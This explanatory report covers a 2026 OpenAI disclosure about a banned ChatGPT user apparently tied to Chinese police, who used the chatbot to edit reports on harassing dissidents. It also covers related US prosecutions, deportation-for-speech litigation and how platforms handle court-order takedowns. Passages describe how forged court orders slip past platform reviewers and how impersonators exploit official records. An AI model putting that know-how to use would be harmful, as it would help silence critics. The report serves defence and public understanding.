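# Impersonating US immigration officials and forging US court documents to silence Chinese dissidents

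## What OpenAI found and where the claims come from

On 25 February 2026 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reported that it had banned the account of a person linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had edited internal reports with ChatGPT about secret operations against critics of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), in China and abroad. According to the user, operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, forged documents from a US county court, filed thousands of false complaints about a critic's social media posts, and announced the death of a dissident who was alive. OpenAI found public traces consistent with the false complaints and the false death announcement. It found none of the impersonation or the forged court documents, so the user's word is the only evidence for those two operations.

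### The account and the status reports

Nearly everything known about the case comes from ten pages of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one of a series of reports on scams and propaganda campaigns whose accounts the company has shut down. OpenAI calls the holder of the banned account "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement" and gives no name, rank or province. That phrase could describe a serving officer, a civilian employee or a contractor. Journalists used more definite wording. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, wrote of "a Chinese law enforcement official", and the title of Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) also drops "associated with".

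OpenAI also doesn't explain how it made the link. For a different set of accounts in the same publication, it cited prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China and activity during mainland business hours. For this ChatGPT user, it gives readers little evidence except the way the user wrote. By OpenAI's paraphrase, the user wrote like someone reporting on operators in their own province and posts by their own unit. Four months later, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described the earlier user in the same words when it reported that other accounts from China had asked for insults against Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li".

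The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit and polish status reports, which were periodic internal accounts of what operators had been doing. OpenAI learned of the campaign from these reports. The user called the operators' work "cyber special operations", meaning covert action, online and offline, against critics and foreign targets. The operations themselves ran without ChatGPT. The user did once ask for help planning one, against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but a later status report suggested that the operation had gone ahead anyway.

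OpenAI started with what looked like an organisation's paperwork and then had to look for its accounts, whereas investigators at social media companies usually start with suspicious accounts and try to work out which organisation is behind them. Drafts of this kind reveal more than posts because their writers set out purposes and methods. But each claim went through several steps before it reached the public. Operators did something, or said they had; someone wrote it up, presumably for superiors; the ChatGPT user pasted it in; and OpenAI paraphrased it, quoting no more than a few terms. All of the material came through a single ChatGPT account.

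OpenAI tested the claims through open-source investigation, searching for matching material that anyone can find online. It found posts, hashtags and fake accounts that closely resembled some of what the user had described. Other claims resembled conduct that US prosecutors had alleged years earlier. OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove the rest, sometimes because only the platforms hold the records, such as who filed a complaint, and sometimes because the events took place offline. A good match is evidence that somebody did what the user described, but it doesn't establish whether that person worked with the user.

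### Silencing a critic and persuading a public

Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, told reporters that the case revealed a lot about China's strategy for "covert influence operations and transnational repression", Axios reported. The two activities have different aims, though the same people can carry out both with the same fake accounts.

Transnational repression is a government's attempt to silence or punish its critics who live abroad. Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors political rights, has helped to popularise the term since 2021. The Congressional Research Service quotes its definition as governments "reaching across borders to silence dissent among diasporas and exiles", through methods ranging from assassination and abduction to digital threats and the intimidation of relatives. Freedom House advises democratic governments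 to adopt an official definition that also covers the perpetrators (states and their proxies) and the victims (people abroad who share a national connection with that state).

The organisation's best-known statistic covers less than its definition does. In *Collaboration and Resistance*, Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026) count only direct, physical incidents, of which there were 1,375 between 2014 and 2025. China accounts for 319 of them, nearly a quarter and more than any other country, according to Kurlantzick (2026) in *中国诱使一位美国学者参加会议随后将其逮捕*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The total excludes false complaints to social media companies, so it does little to show how common the ChatGPT user's kind of work is.

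A covert influence operation targets an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives the company's current definition: "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who hide who they are or what they intend. Such an operation fails if nobody reads its posts, whereas a death threat can still work as repression if only the victim sees it.

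OpenAI filed the Chinese case under covert influence operations, a label that fits some of the tactics better than others. Posing as an immigration official to intimidate one dissident requires no audience. According to the user, the forged court document went to a social media platform. The mass complaints also went to platforms, where the operators aimed them at the automated systems that restrict posts and accounts. Lookalike accounts, which use a real critic's name and picture, deceive people who search for that critic, but they work by making the real account harder to find and don't need to persuade anyone. The false death notice comes closest to an influence operation because the operators posted it widely for strangers to believe, though OpenAI presents it, too, as an attempt to harass the man himself.

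People inside the company seem to have noticed the poor fit. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, wrote in OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that this was "not persuasion in the traditional sense" and called it "the weaponization of platform governance". The second phrase fits the complaints and the forged court papers, which operators use to try to turn a platform's own rules against a user, but not the impersonation of immigration officials, which is intimidation and involves no platform. Baker also argued that likes and shares are the wrong way to measure such work, and proposed looking at institutional capacity instead, meaning the teams, staff and routine behind it. Baker seems right about likes and shares, but capacity measures effort, and knowing how many officers a province employs would not show whether any dissident fell silent.

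### The police ministry and Spamouflage

OpenAI's references to "Chinese law enforcement" and "public security services" suggest that the ChatGPT user worked for the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police force, though OpenAI does not name the ministry as the user's employer. The force has local branches, and some of their officers specialise in the internet. In a US criminal complaint over the disruption of dissidents' video meetings, the Justice Department identified one defendant as a ministry officer stationed in Zhejiang province as part of a "Network Security Corps". The user's mentions of provincial teams are consistent with this structure.

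US technology companies had tied online propaganda to the Chinese police before. Spamouflage is a long-running network of fake pro-Beijing accounts that researchers at Graphika, a firm that analyses social media, first identified in 2019. For years investigators suspected that several clusters of accounts belonged together but could not prove it. In August 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said it had proved the connection. In *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, Rosen (2023) announced that the company had removed thousands of accounts and pages, traced the activity across more than 50 apps, and linked it to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement", almost the same words OpenAI used two and a half years later.

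The Washington Times (2023) quoted Meta's investigators describing an operation with people spread across China who seemed to receive their internet access and content from a central source. DW reported that many of the accounts appeared to have come from commercial spam dealers in countries such as Vietnam and Bangladesh. The operation's targets included Taiwan, the United States, Australia, Britain, Japan and Chinese speakers around the world. Meta judged it a failure with the public. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Nimmo, then at Meta, called it the largest such operation known, "though unsuccessful", and that most of its followers were also fake accounts.

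Nimmo was among the Graphika researchers who first spotted the network, spoke for Meta when it made the attribution, and now works at OpenAI. His experience is a good reason to think the people reading the ChatGPT user's drafts understood what they were reading. But his involvement at all three firms is also a reason not to treat their findings as fully independent.

The drafts contain evidence of a connection to Spamouflage. The ChatGPT user claimed that operators had built a website to publish sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents and put psychological pressure on them, and described the site as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". OpenAI found the same Chinese term in the logo of revealscum, a website it had tied to Spamouflage in May 2024, well before the dated requests in this case. The term is specific enough that coincidence is unlikely, but the match doesn't show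 whether the user's own colleagues built the site or the user was reporting on somebody else's work.

### The complaint against the "912" group

US prosecutors have described police officers doing this kind of work much more fully. On 17 April 2023 they unsealed a complaint in a federal court in Brooklyn against 34 officers of the Ministry of Public Security. According to the Justice Department's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, the officers belonged, or had belonged, to a Beijing task force called the "912 Special Project Working Group". *Justice Department Charges 40 Chinese Agents in Transnational Repression Scheme* (Schmitz, 2023) lists the two counts as conspiracy to transmit interstate threats and conspiracy to commit interstate harassment.

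Prosecutors allege in an 89-page complaint that the group ran thousands of fake personas, some posing as Americans. New members received a guide to setting up accounts with temporary email addresses and to posting in a way that would not look like "flooding". Supervisors tracked each officer's performance and rewarded those who ran several personas without detection. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that the group worked from the offices of Beijing's Municipal Public Security Bureau, with dozens of laptops, television sets, and beds for round-the-clock shifts. Its leaders sent out "taskings", which were orders to post on a theme. In May 2022, for example, they ordered officers to use the second anniversary of George Floyd's death to attack American policing.

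That order was for influence work, but others were for repression. The Justice Department alleges that ministry headquarters had a standing order to harass one well-known critic, whom the department calls Victim-1, and that officers used their fake accounts to make death threats and to demand that US authorities arrest this person. One officer allegedly posted about Victim-1 on Facebook 120 times. Officers also broke into dissidents' video meetings, in one case drowning out the speakers with loud music, screams and threats. Stars and Stripes reported an allegation that the group had placed a US-based dissident's father in China under house arrest.

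A companion complaint covers conduct closer to the false reports that the ChatGPT user described. It concerns Julien Jin, who used to work in China for the video company Zoom, and nine others, including six ministry officers. According to Schmitz, prosecutors say that Jin and his co-conspirators fabricated evidence of misconduct to get Zoom's US staff to shut down meetings about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

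Private researchers and a Meta spokesperson said the 912 group's social media activity was part of the Spamouflage network, according to a CNN story on the website of KVIA, a Texas television station. The complaint against the group does not mention Spamouflage. The CNN story also cites an affidavit in which an FBI agent put the number of officers involved at "hundreds" across the country.

No court has tested these allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations at the time. Prosecutors believe that all 34 defendants live in China. The Justice Department lists them as at large on a page last updated in November 2024, and there appears to have been no public step in the case since, such as an arrest, plea or trial. On the day the charges against the 34 were announced, American officials also announced a third case, in which FBI agents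 arrested two New York residents on charges connected with an undeclared Chinese police outpost in Manhattan, TIME reported. A New York man was convicted over that outpost in May 2026, according to IANS's *Chinese diaspora, activists in US face growing transnational repression* (2026).

The 912 complaint partly supports the ChatGPT user's claims. Brooklyn prosecutors, working from quite different evidence, had already described police officers with fake accounts, something like quotas, and orders to harass named dissidents abroad. They had also alleged attempts to recruit sympathetic outsiders to spread the group's material, which also appear in the user's drafts. But the Justice Department did not mention officers posing as American officials or forging American court papers when it announced the charges, so the prosecutors' case does not support the user's account on those two points.

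### The claimed scale, and pressure offline

The figures for the size of the "cyber special operations" come from the ChatGPT user. According to OpenAI, one draft described 300 operators working in the user's province on Chinese and foreign platforms, and other drafts referred to similar teams in other provinces. The user claimed that the operations ran on more than 300 foreign platforms as well as on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat. The user said they used thousands of accounts, many of them fake or directed by the operation, and had produced millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones. The user also wrote that the teams were using AI models on their own machines.

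Over time, the user referred to more than 100 tactics. The drafts grouped them under themes such as suppressing content, attacking a critic's legitimacy, exerting psychological pressure and exploiting platforms. Some are common among troll farms, such as burying a conversation under irrelevant posts. Others are more personal and called for operators to stoke quarrels inside dissident communities, hack livestreams and target dissidents' mental health.

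OpenAI treated these numbers cautiously. Its summary refers to at least hundreds of staff, scores of platforms and dozens of tactics, all well below what the user's figures would allow. China has 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland, and if each had a team of 300, the total would be 9,300. OpenAI did not make that calculation, and no public evidence would justify it, because one province's figure from one draft is not a reliable guide to the size of the other teams. The FBI's "hundreds" for the 912 group in 2023 covered the whole country. The figure of 300 operators for a single province two years later may mean that the work had grown, that the user was counting a wider range of jobs, or that the report exaggerated to make its writers look good.

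The operation posted in large volume but drew little engagement. In one update, the user recorded that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts across over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than three in a thousand, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

The offline work is harder to dismiss in this way because it didn't depend on readers. OpenAI says that the user repeatedly stressed the need to combine online and offline operations, especially against critics inside China. One draft described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. In another, the user explained how officers might make false accusations against a suspect to an employer or landlord, or put up posters about the suspect in their home town. In a third incident, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's family, photographed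 them, and circulated the pictures online as though the posters were authentic.

OpenAI could not check any of these events, because an online search could not confirm them. But other people have also reported pressure on families. Kurlantzick describes an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, whose reporters interviewed more than 100 people in 23 countries whom the Chinese authorities had targeted. Interviewees said that after they spoke out abroad, Chinese police approached their relatives at home. Twenty-two said that they had received physical threats or that people linked to the CCP had attacked them.

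Most of this pressure depends on powers that police officers have only in their own country. A Chinese officer has no authority to arrest or question anyone in the United States, and a landlord in California has no reason to fear one. An operator who wants official leverage over a dissident there has to falsely claim the authority of an American institution.

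## Posing as US immigration officials

According to the ChatGPT user, Chinese operators once posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. OpenAI describes the incident in one sentence and does not name the dissident, who was "apparently based in the United States".

OpenAI doesn't give a date or place, or say whether the operators met the dissident in person or made contact from a distance. OpenAI was paraphrasing when it used the word "disguised", which could describe a phone call or email as well as a visit with uniforms and badges. It also doesn't say which law the dissident had supposedly broken or which agency the operators claimed to represent. The threats available to them would depend on the agency. For example, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people, while Citizenship and Immigration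 Services decides applications for green cards and asylum.

The result is also unknown. OpenAI contrasts the operation's little-read posts with "allegedly high-impact outreach to the targets themselves", and the immigration warning seems to be part of that outreach. The user claimed that harassment had led some dissidents to post less or give up entirely, but OpenAI doesn't connect any of them with this warning. Lyngaas's CNN article, *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, describes the warning in nearly the same terms as OpenAI and attributes it to the ChatGPT user.

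The warning is undated, so it is unclear whether it came before or after the US government began a campaign to detain and deport noncitizens over pro-Palestinian activism. The user was sending requests to ChatGPT in October 2025, after the campaign had begun, but some of the operations in the drafts went back to the summer of 2023, before it started.

### What the dissident had to believe

For the warning to work, the dissident had to believe that it came from an immigration official, that the statements were illegal, and that making them could mean losing the right to stay in the country. OpenAI mentions only the disguise and the accusation. The threat to immigration status is an inference from the disguise, since someone who only wanted to accuse a person of a crime could more naturally pose as a police officer. Such a threat would mean little to a US citizen, but an asylum seeker deported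 to China could end up in the hands of the authorities they had criticised. OpenAI does not indicate this dissident's immigration status.

Impersonating an official is easier by phone than in person, but it can still fail. In late 2021 Matthew Ziburis, a former Florida prison guard working for a Chinese harassment scheme, called the dissident Arthur Liu and posed as a member of the US Olympic Committee. He wanted passport numbers for Liu and his daughter Alysa, a figure skater preparing for the Beijing Winter Olympics, National Review reported. Liu refused, and later said he had felt that "something fishy was going on". The request for passport numbers gave Liu a reason to stop and think. An impersonator who only delivers a warning, without asking for anything on the spot, gives the target less reason to test the story.

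The accusation was false if it referred to American criminal law. Criticising a foreign government or its ruling party is not a crime in the United States, and the First Amendment would not allow Congress to make it one. The exceptions to free speech, such as true threats and incitement to imminent violence, do not depend on the speaker's citizenship. In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), a case about an Australian-born union leader, the Supreme Court said foreigners living in the United States have freedom of speech.

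Whether noncitizens can be deported for their speech is less clear, because American courts treat deportation as a civil measure, not as punishment for a crime. In *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952) the Supreme Court let the government deport foreigners who had once belonged to the Communist Party. A noncitizen who can't be prosecuted for a statement might therefore still be deported for it. Since 2025 the US government has been testing how far it can go in deporting noncitizens for what they say.

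### Speech and deportation since 2025

The best-known case is that of Mahmoud Khalil, an Algerian citizen and US permanent resident prominent in the Columbia University protests against Israel's war in Gaza. Reuters journalists Raymond and Allen (2026) report in *Palestinian activist Mahmoud Khalil asks US Supreme Court to hear case* that immigration agents arrested him in the lobby of his university residence in March 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had invoked a little-used provision of the Immigration and Nationality Act to declare him removable, citing his part in the protests. Khalil spent about three months in detention before a district judge ordered his release.

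In January 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia overturned that judge's decision by two to one. The majority held that Khalil could raise his free speech claim when appealing against a removal order, but not in a district court. In April the Board of Immigration Appeals rejected his challenge to an order removing him to Algeria or Syria. He asked the Supreme Court to hear his case in October, and a lower court's order prevents the government from detaining him again until the justices rule.

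Immigration courts are part of the Justice Department, not the federal judiciary, and appeals courts disagree about whether noncitizens must go through them before a federal judge can consider a claim like Khalil's. This affects how real the danger is, because where they must, a person with a good First Amendment defence may have to wait in detention before a federal judge hears it.

*AAUP v. Rubio* challenges the whole policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia, filed the case in March 2025 for the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association. According to the institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, Judge William Young held a two-week trial and ruled in September 2025 that officials had pursued a policy of arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizen students and academics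 who took part in pro-Palestinian protest. He found that the officials meant to deter such speech and that the policy violated the First Amendment. In January 2026 he declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also gave the two associations' members a quick way to challenge any adverse change to their immigration status, but the appeals court has put that part of the order on hold.

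The appeal is before the First Circuit in Boston. In August the plaintiffs, led by AAUP (2026), argued that the right of noncitizens to political speech "holds even in the context of deportation". They also disputed the government's position that immigration law bars the district court from hearing their claims. The government answered on 29 October in *Government's Response and Reply* (2026), which the institute has posted. Both sides have finished their written arguments, and the court has not yet set a date for oral argument.

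The remedy is also in dispute. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, the ACLU of Maine wants the court to block the policy for everyone. It objects that an order protecting only the associations' members would force the associations to give the government their membership lists, which would scare people away from joining.

Another district judge, Noël Wise in California, ruled against the government on 28 August 2026 in a suit by Stanford University's student newspaper. She concluded that the government cannot use two provisions of immigration law to revoke visas or deport students because it disapproves of their protected speech, according to *Stanford Daily wins suit against targeting of international student speech* (Moore, 2026). She also found the government's use of the provisions unconstitutionally vague. She issued a declaration but no injunction ordering the government to stop. The Ninth Circuit has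 since agreed to speed up the government's appeal, Law360 reported in *9th Circ. Fast-Tracks Trump Admin's Student Speech Appeal*.

Judges Young and Wise have both ruled against the government on the free speech question, but no appeals court has yet decided it in any of these three cases. A lawyer could tell a worried dissident that the recent rulings were encouraging, but could not promise that nobody would ever detain them over a speech.

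All three cases, however, arose from pro-Palestinian advocacy, not criticism of the Chinese Communist Party. The Justice Department has charged people who harass the party's critics. A dissident who knew this would have good reason to doubt that an American official objected to posts about Beijing.

But frightened people don't always think through the law. Moore reports that international students at the *Stanford Daily* took their names off articles, quit, or asked editors to remove old pieces. "Noncitizen students heard the warning and heeded", Judge Wise wrote. They were reacting to what the government had done to other people. Someone who has watched those arrests will probably find a fake warning more believable in 2026 than in 2023. That doesn't show why the operators in the user's account chose their disguise, since they may have used it before any of the arrests.

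### The federal impersonation offence

If the incident happened as the user described, it was probably a federal crime under section 912 of Title 18 of the US Code. The section is unrelated to the Beijing police task force with the same number. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine, or both, according to Justia's *Officer or employee of the United States* (2020).

The U.S. Department of Justice's *1470. False Personation*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, explains that Section 912 contains two separate offences. Both require a false claim to be a federal officer or employee. The impostor commits one by also "acting as such", and the other by using the false identity to demand or obtain something of value, such as money or a document. The Ninth Circuit's *24.9 False Impersonation of Federal Officer or Employee (18 U.S.C. § 912)*, a model jury instruction, follows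 the same structure and says that the government must prove each element beyond reasonable doubt.

The false-claim requirement seems easily met here, because immigration officers work for the federal government. Posing as a city police officer would not meet it. Neither would Ziburis's call to Liu, because he posed as a representative of the US Olympic Committee, which is not a government agency. A spoken claim is enough, so the operators would not have needed a badge or a uniform. But prosecutors would have to prove what the operators said, and the only public evidence of that is OpenAI's paraphrase of a draft.

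As for the second element, the user mentioned a warning but no demand for money or papers, and it would be a stretch to call a dissident's silence a thing of value. "Acting as such" fits better. An officer might tell someone in an official capacity that they have broken the law, so the warning itself would probably count.

The operators' political purpose would not obviously help them in court. In *United States v. Jeremy Wade*, a 2020 case from the Seventh Circuit, the defendant had left a woman a card with a handwritten note suggesting a date. Prosecutors charged him with impersonating a federal employee and acting as one, and asked the judge to stop him from arguing that his romantic motive made him less culpable.

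Prosecutors bring few of these cases. TRAC, a research organisation that compiles federal enforcement records, counted 21 prosecutions and 16 convictions under section 912 in the first nine months of fiscal year 2026.

Arresting the operators would be harder than deciding what to charge them with. If they visited the dissident in person, they or their local helpers might still be in the United States. If they called from China, American police could not arrest them there, and the two countries have no extradition treaty. Prosecutors had this problem with the 34 Beijing officers and with the co-defendants of a Queens man who had posed as a pro-democracy campaigner while spying on dissidents. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced his conviction, all four co-defendants, who were officials of China's Ministry of State Security, were still free.

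### Real officers and hired investigators

US prosecutors say China's helpers in the United States have also included people with real credentials. In July 2022 a Brooklyn grand jury indicted Ziburis and four others, including Craig Miller, a serving deportation officer in Minneapolis, and Derrick Taylor, a retired Department of Homeland Security agent who had become a private investigator in California.

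The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Individuals Indicted for Crimes Related to Transnational Repression Scheme* describes how information about dissidents allegedly reached the people harassing them. An associate of the plotters hired Taylor to get passport details and photographs, flight records and immigration records. Taylor passed the job to Miller and another officer, who took the information from a restricted law enforcement database. Taylor then gave it to the associate. The searches covered two dissidents, according to an FBI affidavit. Miller eventually told FBI agents that he had run the searches and that Taylor had given him a gift card in return.

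Prosecutors charged both men with obstructing justice, and Taylor also with making a false statement to the FBI, but charged neither with the harassment. Miller allegedly deleted his text messages with Taylor from his phone while agents were interviewing him. Taylor allegedly told agents that he got the records from a friend who used the "Black Dark Web".

Ziburis pleaded guilty in 2023 to conspiring to act as a foreign agent and to commit interstate harassment. The alleged organiser, Qiang Sun, stayed in China, where US authorities could not arrest him. Neither the Justice Department nor the press seems to have reported a plea, verdict or sentence for Miller or Taylor, although the court's docket may list one.

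Miller was a real immigration officer with access to government records, which the impostors in the ChatGPT user's account presumably lacked. Impostors with access to these records could sound much more like officials, for example by reciting a target's passport number or last flight. The plotters allegedly had such details about dissidents by 2022, but no public evidence connects those records with the incident the user described.

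Michael McMahon, a former New York police sergeant, was working as a private investigator, not posing as an official, when he took a job watching a New Jersey resident whom China accused of corruption. The job was part of Operation Fox Hunt, China's campaign to bring back people it wants to prosecute. The Japan Times (2025) reported that a jury had found McMahon guilty in 2023 of interstate stalking and of acting as an agent of China without notifying the US attorney general. The jury acquitted him of conspiring to act as a foreign agent. In April 2025 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

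The scheme was meant to force the man to return to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Private Investigator Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison*. The pressure ranged from Facebook messages to a threatening note on his door, Associated Press reporter Peltz wrote in *Ex-NYPD officer sentenced to 18 months after conviction for helping China stalk*. McMahon said he had believed he was investigating an embezzler. President Trump later pardoned him, according to NTD's *Trump Pardons Ex-Police Sergeant Convicted of Acting as CCP Agent*.

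McMahon's clients hired him for skills he had, and they wanted their target to return to China. The operators the user described claimed an authority they did not have, apparently to silence a dissident. The evidence also differs, because a jury heard the case against McMahon, while no court has tested the user's story.

### Impostors who want money

Ordinary criminals pose as federal officials too. OpenAI describes a group, very likely in Cambodia, that targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms, impersonated real lawyers, and offered to recover the victims' losses. They also ran a fake website for the Internet Crime Complaint Center, the FBI unit that takes reports of online crime. Visitors who clicked a button to file a complaint reached an impostor on the messaging app Telegram.

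The scammers made some of their props with ChatGPT, including a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. They then asked for money in advance, such as a 15 per cent "service fee". The FBI issued a public alert warning that the scammers were targeting vulnerable people, particularly the elderly.

The same methods would work for someone posing as an immigration agent, and a target might not at first be able to tell a thief from a political operator. OpenAI notes that some scammers try to alarm their targets about a supposed legal risk. A thief will eventually ask for money, while a political operator may ask only for the target's silence. Political operators sometimes want personal details too, as in Ziburis's call to Liu.

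### Checking a supposed official and reporting an impostor

A target contacted by phone or online can ask for the official's name, agency and office, end the conversation, and call the agency back. The target should get the number from the agency's own website. Typing the address is safer than following a link, since the Cambodian group's victims reached a fake FBI page. Knowing a target's passport number or immigration history does not prove that a caller is an official, given the allegations against Miller and Taylor.

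A demand to stop criticising a foreign government is also a clue that the message is fake, because immigration officers have no power to order this. The US government normally opens a deportation case with a written notice to appear before an immigration judge, and an immigration lawyer can check whether such a case exists.

Visitors at the door are harder to deal with because they may be genuine. The target can ask to see identification, call a lawyer, and ask the local police to confirm who the visitors are. Physical resistance is a bad idea whether or not the visitors are real officials.

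The FBI has a web page on transnational repression where victims can report attempts by foreign governments to stalk, intimidate or assault people in the United States. A report is more useful if it includes the date, the phone number or address, the exact words used and any messages. After the arrests of 2025, some noncitizens will understandably be reluctant to contact a federal agency, but they can ask a lawyer to report for them.

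## Forging county court documents to get an account removed

The ChatGPT user was quoting a Chinese security official when describing the forged court documents, so this claim is more indirect than most of the user's others. The official had said that operators forged documents from a US county court and presented them to a social media platform, hoping to get an account removed. According to OpenAI, the official said the attempt was never completed but showed potential.

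OpenAI doesn't name the platform, the county or the official, and gives no date. It doesn't describe the documents, which could have been a judgment, an injunction or the opening papers of a lawsuit. It also doesn't specify whether the operators wanted one post removed or a whole account suspended. Lyngaas wrote that they were trying to take down a Chinese dissident's account. That is likely, given the operation's other targets, but OpenAI's text doesn't confirm it.

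The attempt may have stalled because the platform rejected the documents or asked for proof that the operators couldn't supply, or because the operators lost interest. The user claimed that the wider campaign had brought down some dissidents' accounts, but OpenAI doesn't connect any of those accounts with forged documents. Nobody has publicly identified an account that a platform removed because of the forgeries, though some press reports imply that they worked.

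The admission that the attempt fell short makes the story slightly more believable, because an official inventing achievements would probably have invented a better one. But officials also have reasons to describe an abandoned experiment as promising.

### How a genuine court order reaches a platform

If a post falsely accuses a restaurant owner of poisoning customers, she can sue its author, usually in a state court. Many states organise their trial courts by county. She is unlikely to sue the platform, because a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from most claims over what their users post.

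The court clerk gives her case a number and opens a docket, a running list of everything the parties file and the judge decides. She then has to serve the defendant, which means formally delivering the court papers to him. If he never answers, the judge can enter a default judgment without hearing his side. A judge who rules for her may declare the post defamatory and order the defendant to delete it. The clerk records the signed order on the docket.

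If the defendant ignores the order or has vanished, the owner can send a copy to the platform. Google's procedure for this covers its search results and the products on which it hosts other people's content. Google says in *Circumvention, counterfeit, and court orders*, a help page current in June 2026, that it accepts only valid orders signed by a judge. The sender uploads the order through a web form, lists the address of every page concerned, quotes the offending text, and points to the part of the order that requires its removal. Google "may voluntarily remove" the material if the order identifies specific addresses and indicates that the content breaks the law.

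Removal is voluntary because a court can normally give orders only to the parties in a case and to people acting with them. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has spent years collecting suspicious takedown orders, discussed an example on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. A court had approved an order, apparently drafted by one side's lawyers, that purported to bind Google. Volokh expected Google to realise that it wasn't bound, since it was neither a party nor working with one.

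The California Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Hassell v. Bird* (2018). A lawyer had won a default judgment over reviews on Yelp, and the trial judge had ordered Yelp to remove them, although she had never sued the company. The Supreme Court threw out the order against Yelp by a vote of four to three. Three justices in the majority relied on Section 230, and the fourth objected that Yelp had not had its own chance to be heard in court. The decision binds only California's courts, though many of the largest platforms have their headquarters in the state.

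Google does not accept court orders directed at Google itself through its web form and requires formal service. It then determines what the order requires it to do and whether to appeal.

Platforms have good reasons to act on court orders they could ignore. An employee reviewing complaints usually can't tell whether a restaurant gave someone food poisoning, but a judge has had a chance to look at the evidence. Google's *Government requests to remove content* explains that the company follows some orders because it defers to the courts' authority to decide what is illegal. It also treats rulings as evidence, and is more likely to remove links to material that a court has found false, sometimes even outside the court's jurisdiction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Libel takedown injunctions and fake notarizations* describes plaintiffs who know this and seek an injunction solely to show it to Google,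 without expecting the author to obey.

Google's rules may differ from those of the platform the user described, and they concern particular pages. An order that declares one post defamatory is a reason to remove that post, but not obviously a reason to close the account. Operators who wanted a dissident's whole account removed would therefore have been asking for more than such orders usually support.

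### Where a forgery gets in, and what catches it

A forger exploits what the platform and the post's author don't know. The platform was not in court, so it relies on the sender to tell it that there was a case. The author would know whether anyone had sued them, but may not hear about the document until the post is gone.

*Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)* (Volokh, 2021), a law review article about schemes to make online material disappear, contains the closest documented parallel to the user's story. In 2016 somebody sent Google a forged default judgment from Miami-Dade County, Florida, in which a company called MergeworthRX appeared to have won a libel case against Celia Ampel, a business reporter. Google removed her article from its search results. MergeworthRX had never sued Ampel, and the case number belonged to a different lawsuit. Volokh also explained this in The Volokh Conspiracy,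 where he reprinted the law review article's introduction as *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*.

A reviewer who had looked up that number would have caught the forgery. The reviewer would need to open the court's record and compare the names, date and text of the order with the submitted document, since a forger can easily copy a number from a real case. Many courts, including Miami-Dade's, put their records online. Federal courts share one national system for electronic records, but state courts have no equivalent, and some county records are hard to access remotely. For those, the reviewer can contact the clerk using details from the court's website, not from the document.

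A court clerk can't always confirm that an order is genuine. If a judge has sealed the file, the clerk can tell a caller at most that it is sealed. Volokh proposes that courts issuing sealed orders, such as orders clearing a person's criminal record, create a way to confirm that a copy matches the original without revealing anything else.

Reviewers can also check the sender's identity. A plaintiff who has won a real case usually has a lawyer whose name is on the docket and whose contact details are in a state bar directory. An anonymous sender, or a "lawyer" who uses a free email address and has no bar listing, should make the reviewer suspicious. Sometimes the text of the order is enough to show that it is fake. In 2012 Google listed fake orders that it had received from the United States, Canada, India and Peru, along with the clues that had exposed them. One supposed Canadian order complained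 of defamation on three pages of a web forum but didn't cite the law, The Next Web (2012) reported.

Volokh also advises website owners to ask whoever wrote the disputed material about the order. This would work especially well when the order is against a dissident, who could often say at once that nobody had sued them. That answer isn't conclusive, because a person can lose a real case by default without learning of it, but it gives the platform a reason to look at the docket.

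A user whose post was removed because of a court order should ask the platform for a copy of the order and the case number, then call the court clerk. Google may also send the notices it receives, with personal contact details removed, to Lumen, an independent public database of takedown requests. It may link to the Lumen entry where the missing material used to be, so the user can read the order instead of relying on the platform's description of it.

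### Volokh's count of suspicious orders

Lumen also made it possible to estimate how common forgeries are. Volokh had heard of a few fake court orders in the summer of 2016 and went looking for more. Lumen held about eleven million notices by the time Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices* described his research.

He found about 700 seemingly legitimate orders from US libel cases that people had submitted to Google between 2012 and mid-October 2016. He also found more than 200 that were forged, fraudulent or at least highly suspicious:

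| What Volokh found | Number |
|---|---|
| Apparent forgeries of court orders | over 90 |
| Real cases with a defendant who probably didn't exist | over 30 |
| Real cases in which the defendant apparently lied about having written the post | likely over 30 |
| Orders aimed at government documents or newspaper articles that the defendant had not written | about 10 |
| Cases with no real attempt to find and notify the defendant | about 60 |

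Suspicious orders therefore made up more than a fifth of the roughly 900 in Volokh's collection, and apparent forgeries about a tenth. Both shares are rough, partly because the count of forgeries includes some from after October 2016 and some that people had sent to other hosting companies. Volokh judged himself which documents were fake, although a missing docket entry is strong evidence of forgery. He also suspected that some of the 700 involved frauds too subtle for him to detect.

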